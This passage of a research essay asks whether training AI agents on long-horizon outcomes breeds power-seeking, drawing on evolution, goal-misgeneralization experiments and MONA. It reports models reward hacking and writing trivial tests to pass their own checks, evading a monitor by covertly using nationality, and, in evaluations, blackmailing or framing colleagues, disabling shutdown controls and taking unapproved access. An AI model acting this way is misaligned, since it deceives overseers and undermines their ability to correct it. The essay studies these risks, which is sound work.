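An agent rewarded only for food got stuck and did much worse than one that wandered at random. The most successful agent was rewarded mainly for doing things it hadn't done recently.

Singh and colleagues contrast these rewards with the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leave the best policy unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. The worm-hunting agent needed a permanent change to its reward, because its faulty model would never have led it to a good policy if it had been rewarded only for eating.

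This supports Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, since a limited agent got better results when it valued something other than the result. The evidence for drives towards power is weaker. The useful drives were for play and exploration, and neither agent could accumulate anything. The researchers also chose novelty as a candidate because they expected it to help. Most importantly, they searched over reward functions, as evolution does when it changes what animals enjoy. A developer who trains the shop's agent on its bank balance keeps the reward function fixed and changes the policy.

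### Status and the number of children

Among people, social status is the closest thing to power in this sense. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) define it as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly through the deference or admiration of others. They combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, herders, gardeners and farmers. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. They measured status by physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence.

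Men with higher status had more reproductive success. The average correlation was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), which accounts for about 4% of the variation between men. The figure for rank and mating success in males of other primate species was 0.80. Both figures are on a transformed scale that barely changes small correlations, but 0.80 on that scale is an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, which accounts for about 44% of the variation.

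The effect was about the same for foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). It was 0.29 for herders, but that figure came from only 15 results and the difference was not significant. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* likewise found, in 90 human populations, that how unequally people reproduce hardly depends on how they get their food.

Marriage customs made more difference. The link between status and the number of surviving children was about 0.30 in societies that allowed men several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest several reasons why status increases reproductive success less in men than in other male primates, including people's ability to band together against anyone who becomes too dominant. If that reason is right, the reward for power depends partly on whether others can see it and object.

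Status can also come from coercion or from being useful. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, men who could win physical fights had more children within marriage than other men their age. So did men whom others respected for their skill or character, and fewer of these men's children died.

None of this directly shows selection for *seeking* status. A strong, healthy man might gain both status and children without caring about status. If the desire for status had a correlation of 0.3 with having it and affected the number of children in no other way, its correlation with reproductive success would be 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06. A weak effect can matter over many generations, but only if children inherit the desire. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that the descendants of high-status men did not necessarily keep having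 more children, because mutation and sexual reproduction break up successful combinations of genes. The data cover only men, and modern foragers may live differently from ancient ones.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi call their result "consistent with an evolved basis for status pursuit", which seems about right. The wide gap between men and other primates is a reason not to assume that selection on results always favours power to the same degree.

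### Digital organisms that needed stepping stones

An experiment with self-copying computer programs suggests that selection on results will not eventually find every strategy that works. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a system in which these digital organisms mutate and compete for the computing time they need to copy themselves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor, a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else.

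Organisms could gain extra computing time by performing logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs have the same digit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's computing time by 32, while each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by between 2 and 16. The researchers then changed which functions they rewarded.

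| Functions that earned computing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 environments with ten populations in each. Eight environments withheld the reward for one simpler function, and 28 withheld it for two. At least one population evolved EQU in each environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% could easily be due to chance, unlike the drop to zero. The EQU-only populations had tried more programs, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. Such populations might still occasionally evolve EQU, because if their true success rate were 6%, a set of 50 would contain no successes about 5% of the time.

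Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population step by step. EQU first appeared in an organism with 60 instructions, after 111 steps in which an offspring differed from its parent. Removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. But the mutation just before EQU appeared disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

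Even when simpler functions helped an organism reproduce, selection acted only on reproduction and nobody inspected how the organism computed anything, so rewarding those functions was not a form of oversight. It made partial progress count toward reproduction. When partial progress didn't count, selection on the final achievement alone produced nothing, much as an AI agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

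This counts against the simple claim that training on outcomes will produce elaborate strategies for gaining power. Blind trial and error is unlikely to discover a fraud that takes 50 steps and brings no reward until the last one. But many kinds of power bring benefits gradually. A small cash reserve helps the shop a little, a larger one helps more, and good payment records lead to better credit. If the reward depends on the size of the final balance, each of these improvements can increase it, even though the reward arrives only in December.

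A language model also starts from a very different position than the ancestor in Lenski and colleagues' experiment. It has been trained on text about loans, passwords and fraud before it starts work in the shop, so it might attempt a complete scheme without having to assemble it by mutation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about networks that learn from scratch than about capable language models. It also suggests that rewards for progress could make elaborate strategies, including unwanted ones, easier to learn if those strategies pass through the rewarded steps.

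### Slow selection over fast learning

Evolution compensated for its slow feedback by producing animals that learn. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, treats this as a general pattern with two levels. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it depends on real results such as death or bankruptcy. The inner level learns quickly from more frequent signals, but those signals may be misleading.

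Gwern's example is a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions and get one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, they can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a war abroad. Across many companies, good decisions will be more common among the survivors, but learning this way takes a very large number of bankruptcies. Companies therefore use quicker internal measures, such as the number of daily users. Bankruptcy is the backstop that eventually removes companies whose measures have little to do with making money.

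Some AI systems have had the same structure. Gwern describes a DeepMind project that trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. During matches, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing flags. After each set of matches, an outer process replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. The alterations included changes to the internal rewards, so selection on final results determined which intermediate events the agents were rewarded for.

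Selection can also improve an agent's ability to learn without improving its initial performance. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) combined simulated natural selection with ordinary learning. The resulting networks initially did about as well as an unoptimised baseline, but they quickly reached the best possible performance with further training.

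A backstop's weakness is that it works slowly. Gwern notes that a large company such as Sears can take decades to die, and its managers can follow a misguided internal measure throughout that time. Similarly, a human taste for sugar can outlast the conditions in which it was useful. For AI, the worry would be that an inner drive towards resources persists because the outer process takes too long to correct it. That worry is strongest if AI training really has two levels.

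### Which part of evolution resembles training

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes criticises the usual comparison between evolution and machine learning. When reinforcement learning produces a program that plays *Pac-Man*, an outer learning algorithm edits an inner program that chooses the moves. In this comparison, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the human brain it produced is the inner one.

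Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that learning within a human lifetime is a much better guide to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope also rejects the use of human evolution as evidence about AI motives. The two comparisons line up as follows:

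| In people | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | Developers' trial and error with training methods |
| The genome | The network's weights | The training code and reward function |
| Pleasure and pain | No clear counterpart | The reward |
| The brain's connections | What the agent picks up during an episode | The network's weights |

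Pope's case rests on how much more often the brain updates than evolution does. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates once. Reproductive success never enters the brain's learning directly. On this account, people predictably want other things because of a two-level design that no sensible AI developer would copy. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing from this about building a safe car.

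Pope also argues that a child who grows up in a city learns from city life from the start, so modern people were not trained in the ancestral world and then deployed in the modern one. An ancient forager and a modern accountant are therefore the results of two training runs with similar starting code, whereas an AI agent that moves from a shop to a hospital keeps its trained weights.

The lifetime comparison gives a different prediction about instrumental drives. Singh and colleagues describe how something that reliably predicts food or another basic reward can become rewarding itself. Such a learned reward usually fades when the basic reward stops coming, unlike curiosity, which seems to be built in. If the shop's agent learned to value credit in this way, further training could remove the preference once credit stopped helping. But if its weights no longer changed after training, the agent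 would still value credit at the hospital.

Genomes also have less room for knowledge than network weights do. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that drives evolved because it is hard to build a detailed understanding of the world into a brain. They estimate that a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages. A language model learns such things from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it has less need for crude tastes as a substitute for understanding. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that training on outcomes will give AI agents drives like human ones. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will seek power, since an agent with good foresight can work out for itself when power is useful.

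### What defenders of the comparison can answer

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading, particularly its claim that everything animals learn disappears when a generation dies. Some animals do pass on learned behaviour, such as the many songbirds that learn their songs from adults. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that culture might explain how early humans pulled ahead of other species, but not why farming societies later pulled so far ahead of other humans. These objections are mostly about sudden leaps in ability and do little to settle what agents will want.

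The comparison with evolution is better defended as a narrower claim, that selecting for a result need not produce an agent that wants that result. Human evolution proves this, and knowing why it happened in people doesn't show that it can't happen for other reasons. But a single example can't show how often it happens, or that the agent will want power instead. Someone who holds the view associated with Alex Turner, that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal, can accept the human example without concluding that training tends to produce power-seekers.

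Long tasks also make training somewhat more like evolution than Pope's description suggests. During a simulated year, the shop's agent can learn which suppliers are honest and keep notes about them, but its weights don't change. When the shop resets, the notes disappear, as an animal's memories do when it dies. If the algorithm compares eight attempts of 20 million tokens each, the agents process 160 million tokens between updates. This long gap leaves more room for an agent to form its own measures of progress, which training on the final score corrects only slowly. However, the 160 million tokens aren't 160 million rounds of learning, and nothing gives the agent a separate system of pleasures and pains during the year.

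Pope argues that developers have little reason to go much further in this direction. One well-known method for training networks to learn quickly used 10 to 40 times as much computing for its inner learning as for its outer learning. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. This evidence comes from small experiments available in 2023, so it doesn't rule out that longer tasks will make learning within an episode more valuable.

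The remaining difference is that evolution never corrects a brain that is learning the wrong thing, while developers can intervene during training. They can read an agent's emails, stop a run, change the reward or test the agent in a simulated hospital before giving it a real one. This is a strong objection to predicting AI motives from human ones, but only if developers do these things. If they only score the December balance, the agent's conduct during the year goes unchecked, as an animal's does under natural selection.

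Animal breeding may be a better comparison, because breeders choose what to look at. A breeder who selects horses only for their race times will get fast horses, whatever their temper. A breeder who also refuses to breed from horses that bite will probably get calmer ones, if temper runs in families. However, a capable AI agent might figure out when it is being watched, which a horse is unlikely to do.

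## Experiments on what agents trained for results learn to do

Researchers train an AI agent where collecting keys or shields raises its reward, then move it somewhere these items no longer help and see whether it still collects them. An agent that stops was probably treating them as a means to reward, while one that continues has learned a more lasting tendency, which it might carry into different work, such as from a shop to a hospital.

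Few experiments include that second stage, and in most of them the reward arrives much sooner than a year-end balance.

### Keys and shields that no longer help

The agent that kept collecting surplus keys comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had the reverse ratio, so half their keys were useless.

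In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. An agent that sought keys only to open chests would have no reason to do this, so this agent had probably learned to seek keys for their own sake.

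*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training does little to correct this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that has learned to seek keys for their own sake collects them slightly too early but still opens chests, so it loses little reward. It makes long, wasteful detours only when keys are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 100-step detour reduced the value of later rewards by only about 10%.

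This attraction did not depend on a long delay, because each chest paid as soon as the agent opened it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar pattern with shields. Their agents earned a reward of 1 for each apple they collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. Shields earned no reward, but if a monster ran into an agent with a shield, the collision destroyed the monster and the shield. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps stopped seeking shields, and picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random.

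So the shortest episodes produced the most persistent habit, because they ended before shields became useless. Longer episodes helped by including situations where the agent did better without shields. Langosco and colleagues saw the same benefit from variety in *CoinRun*, the game where the agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Placing the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a shop agent can learn when not to use credit only if its training includes situations where credit doesn't help.

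Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned continuously in an environment that never reset. As it became more skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover. Experiencing the results of its actions can therefore teach an agent to stop overusing resources, but only if the damage is reversible.

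### Locking up what rivals need

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Controlling objects therefore also weakened the other team, whereas keys and shields help an agent without taking anything from anyone else.

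Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, at each step, the hiders gained 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team earned anything for handling objects.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there during the unrewarded opening of each game. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, a move the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything.

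This fits the theory that training strengthens whatever raises the reward. Locking up ramps had no benefit until the seekers used them, and soon after that the hiders learned to lock them up, despite dozens of unrewarded steps. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents gather resources at others' expense, and the experiment is also a small example of this.

However, hide-and-seek is a game in which one team's gain is exactly the other's loss, so taking things from rivals is unusually valuable, whereas a shop, for example, can often do well without harming its suppliers. Locking objects also remained useful throughout, so this experiment doesn't show whether the hiders would have kept doing it with no seekers around.

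### Power and points in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, covers a wider range of conduct. It consists of 134 text games in which the player chooses what a character does next. The scenes have labels for harm, rule-breaking and gains in power, which here includes money, physical force, social standing and influence over other characters' well-being.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate agent on each of ten of these games for 50,000 steps. Each agent's only reward was the game's points. The harm and power scores in the table are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

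| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Harm to other characters | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained for points, with penalties for harmful actions | 27.7% | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model not trained on the games | 12.8% | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |

The agents trained for points gained far more power than the random ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which adds up power and violations over all the scenes in a playthrough. An agent that plays well enough to reach more scenes could therefore have higher totals without being more ruthless in each scene.

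The third row shows an agent trained alongside a second model that predicted whether each action was harmful or power-seeking. If the prediction was yes, the agent's estimate of the action's value was lowered. This removed 90% of the extra power but only 7% of the points. The agent therefore didn't need most of that power to score well, although the easiest ways to earn points apparently involved gaining it.

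Mujtaba and colleagues also tried filtering the actions of agents they had already trained for points. When the filter and the agent had equal weight, the power score fell to 96.4, but the agents earned only 15.6% of the available points. An agent penalised during training can look for other ways to score, but a filter added later mostly blocks the ways the agent has already learned. Filtering could also replace one kind of misconduct with another, since deception is often available in the games as a milder alternative to violence.

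Each agent played the same game in training and in testing, so the results don't show whether it would seek power elsewhere.

### Agents rewarded for power itself

Ordinary training might or might not lead an agent to value power. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, skipped that question and made power the reward. They used a measure called empowerment, which for a state s is

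E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

Here Z is the skill the agent chooses, S₊ is a state it reaches later, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much you can learn from the later state about which skill the agent chose. The maximum is over the ways the agent could carry out its skills. An agent has 3 bits of empowerment if it can reliably bring about eight distinguishable outcomes, each with its own skill, and zero bits if it is dead.

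One method trains two policies together. The first practises a variety of skills, which gives an estimate of how much the agent can control from each state. The second receives this estimate as its reward and moves to states where the estimate is high.

Ji and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After a billion steps of training, their agents reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each playthrough, though they were never rewarded for doing so. They gathered wood, made tools and fought off zombies, and early in training they built shelters. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated.

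A power-seeking agent does learn to gather resources and protect itself, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. The researchers nearly built in the gathering, though, by defining empowerment in Crafter as control over the agent's inventory. What a power-seeking agent pursues depends heavily on which outcomes the definition covers. In another experiment, a simulated ant shared an arena with a football. The ant went to the centre when empowerment covered everything in the arena, and to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position.

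### Language models that compete for an audience

Language models start with far more knowledge than these agents, including how to mislead people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. A larger model then played 20 different readers, who each chose the message they preferred. The simpler of two training methods taught each model to imitate its winning messages and the reasoning that led to them.

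The readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't check the claims in them against the product description or the news article. Another model checked the messages against these sources, and the table shows how often it found false or misleading claims. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | After training |
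|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. With 1,024 test products, Qwen's sales figures correspond to about 9 misleading pitches before training and 15 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to 41, which is much less likely to be chance. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success did not always depend on dishonesty.

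El and Zou's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods, so reporting them together makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

In the other method, the models also learned to predict what the readers thought of each message. This richer feedback did not make the models more honest overall, which is unsurprising because the readers commented on what they found persuasive and couldn't tell what was true.

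The study shows how unchecked claims can earn reward when the reward depends on a judge's opinion. It doesn't show that models learn to accumulate influence. Votes and attention are forms of influence, but these models wrote one message at a time and kept nothing from one to the next. The study also involved no long delay.

### Cheating with and without permission

A model might also learn to seek influence even if influence was useless during its training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models trained on programming tasks became broadly misaligned when they learned to cheat, and sabotaged safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B.

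One experiment gave a model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing the tests. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

The researchers then measured misconduct in situations unrelated to those problems. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and learned from emails that the board would expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager broke the rules. The model could increase its own influence by inventing a violation and framing a colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that could detect misaligned AI. Models that had learned to cheat had clearly higher average misconduct scores across ten measures than models that hadn't.

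None of the programming problems gave the model a chance to acquire money or access, so training can't have directly rewarded it for seeking influence. Jose and Stastny attribute the effect to an existing association between cheating and other bad behaviour. In their view, a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like the sort of character that cheats.

Changing the instructions prevented this. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". It still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores elsewhere were very similar to those of models that had never cheated. The model was rewarded for the same cheating, but it learned a different lesson because it now had permission to cheat.

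This remedy may not be reliable. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which permission had no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

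Models given permission to cheat during training can also learn to cheat only when they have that permission. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that exploited a loophole almost every time when a line in the training instructions pointed it out. When the researchers removed the line, the models almost entirely stopped.

### Following one model through training

In 2025, He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing finished models is a poor way to answer this, because models trained in different ways usually also differ in data, size and earlier training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by applying the test to 16 snapshots of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, taken at different points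 in its training.

The test has 76 prompts about topics such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
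| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started. The count rose from 29 responses at the starting point to a peak of 35 at step 200, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The later fall to 9 is much larger. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model also scored lower at the end of reinforcement learning (22.4%) than after imitation (35.5%).

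The judging is a serious weakness. Labels from a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on 75.0% of responses after the imitation stage and on 88.2% at the end. These are exactly the shares of responses in which GPT-4o flagged no instrumental reasoning. The two figures are also identical at most of the other snapshots, and within four percentage points at the rest. The simplest explanation is that the second judge flagged almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage. If so, its labels support neither the rise nor the fall in instrumental reasoning.

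The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, and OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons in writing before it answers. If reinforcement learning made that reasoning longer, as often happens, later snapshots may have had fewer tokens left to describe a plan.

Even if the fall is real, it doesn't contradict the argument about long tasks. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers a program could check, in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where acquiring money or avoiding shutdown rarely helps. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point about these narrow rewards. Their results are evidence against the simpler idea that any reinforcement learning steadily makes a model more inclined to seek power.

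### Taking access when the task requires it

InstrumentalEval scores only what models write. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten finished models control of a simulated computer and recorded their actions. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a job under an account with more privileges than its own. Other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

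The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took the shortcut in 29 of 1,344 runs (2.2%). The total includes some runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the forbidden shortcut as the only way to complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Unlike the agent that chased useless keys, these models mostly took extra access when they needed it for the task. But the researchers didn't train the models, so the results can't show which part of training taught them to do this.

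Searches of the 2026 literature found no experiment that trained language models on long tasks, varied only the length of the tasks, and measured how much money or access the models acquired. Comparing the existing studies can't isolate the effect of task length either. El and Zou trained models on single messages, and Jose and Stastny trained them on single programming problems. Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes, but their longer episodes also gave the agent experience of a world without monsters.

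## Experiments that change how far ahead training looks

Changing only the optimisation horizon, while keeping the task and rewards the same, is a cleaner experiment than lengthening an agent's tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments like this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a training method in which an action earns credit for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect that credit.

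### Two ways to give an action credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step i that makes the return as large as possible on average:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the end of the episode)

MONA keeps the first term and replaces all the others with the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Without Aᵢ, this would be ordinary training with γ set to 0. Aᵢ lets an overseer who expects the shop's stock to sell on Friday reward the agent for buying it on Monday. The agent keeps that reward even if the stock then rots in the storeroom.

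The two methods differ most on plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose the agent redirects the auditor's emails in March and forges invoices in April. In ordinary training, the profit from the forgeries also reinforces the redirection. Under MONA, the redirection is rewarded only if the overseer sees some use for it at the time. If it doesn't seem useful for running the shop, it goes unrewarded, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as the start of a fraud.

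Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of plan multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but not sufficient separately. Redirecting the emails earns nothing without the forgeries, and the auditor would catch the forgeries if the emails weren't redirected. MONA targets only multi-step hacking, not single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

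In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain why they would accept single-step hacks in exchange. A single action is easier to judge than a long plan, and it gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the judging. They also argue that rewarding results over long periods strengthens the incentive to pursue instrumental goals, whereas a single-step hack is more likely to produce useless behaviour.

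### Which parts of the future are worth controlling

The paper supports this reasoning with a theorem about incentives. It uses a causal diagram in which arrows run from the agent's action to the situations it affects, and from each situation to the rewards that depend on it. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's credit.

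Ordinary training counts every later reward, so these chains pass through every later situation. When the shop's agent acts in March, it has an incentive to control the April audit, the June cash reserve and the December balance. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two things and its immediate situation.

MONA therefore removes the direct incentive to gain power for later use, except where the overseer approves of gaining it. Overseers will often approve. For example, any competent shopkeeper would consider a line of credit useful, so MONA could still train the agent to get one openly.

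The proof relies on the arrows in the diagram, so the theorem holds only if the diagram is accurate. If later events influence the approval, they add a new chain of arrows and the incentive returns. Even with an accurate diagram, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer when it judges. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent might acquire a long-term goal that training never rewarded, then choose a single action that commits it to pursuing that goal later.

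Short-sighted training can produce an agent at least as good as its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it. At each step, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over right after it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this policy earns at least as much as the expert from any starting point. If the approval instead comes from the best possible policy, MONA also finds a best possible policy.

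When the reward is flawed, however, the policy that earns the most reward may be a hack, so an overseer that predicts reward perfectly could teach the agent to hack. The overseer instead has to predict what will be useful.

### Writing tests for its own code

Two of the experiments trained a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a solution to a programming problem. A separate copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The trained model then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed. The task imitates a situation in which a developer relies on an agent to help evaluate the agent's own work.

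Both training methods used the same scores. In ordinary training, the score for the code also affected the credit for the tests. MONA based that credit only on the tests' own score, which served as the overseer's approval.

The code score had ten times the weight of the test score. A set of easy tests that lowered the test score by 0.3 would therefore take only 0.03 off the combined score, and the combined score would still rise if the easy tests increased the share of tests passed by more than three percentage points.

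Agents with ordinary training learned to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, they often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's code sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents tended to write code that always returned the same value.

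Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on tests the agents wrote themselves but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back, so a developer who saw only the first score would have chosen the agents that were worse at programming.

It is less obvious why MONA produced good tests. An easy test can be correct, so a judge that checked only correctness would score easy and thorough tests alike. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan raised this problem with Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Lindner thought the judge probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, much as a person might find ten identical tests odd. The researchers didn't try a judge that checked only correctness. With such a judge, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either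 easy or thorough tests, so the result would depend on the agent's existing habits.

The researchers also told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it could already solve most simple problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced honest agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training reinforces this hack once an agent tries it, but it doesn't show how often agents would try it in normal use.

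### Covert use of nationality

In the second task, the model decided whether to accept invented loan applications. It first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made its decision from the summary alone. Another model read the whole summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that using nationality would pay. An applicant's cash flow agreed with the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality agreed with it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average

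0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent that relied on nationality could average 1.

With ordinary training, the agents scored nearly 1, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1. MONA agents also avoided the penalties, but scored about 0.4. The results held across five random seeds.

To check what the agents relied on, the researchers changed each applicant's nationality and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The score of an agent that relied entirely on which of two nationalities the applicant had would drop from 1 to −1, while the score of an agent that relied on cash flow would stay at 0.4. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which shows that they had been covertly using nationality. The MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

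The researchers also tested whether this was really a multi-step hack. They gave the agent's summaries to a copy of Gemini without the loan training and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries alone accounted for most of the agent's performance. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent's two steps had come to depend on each other.

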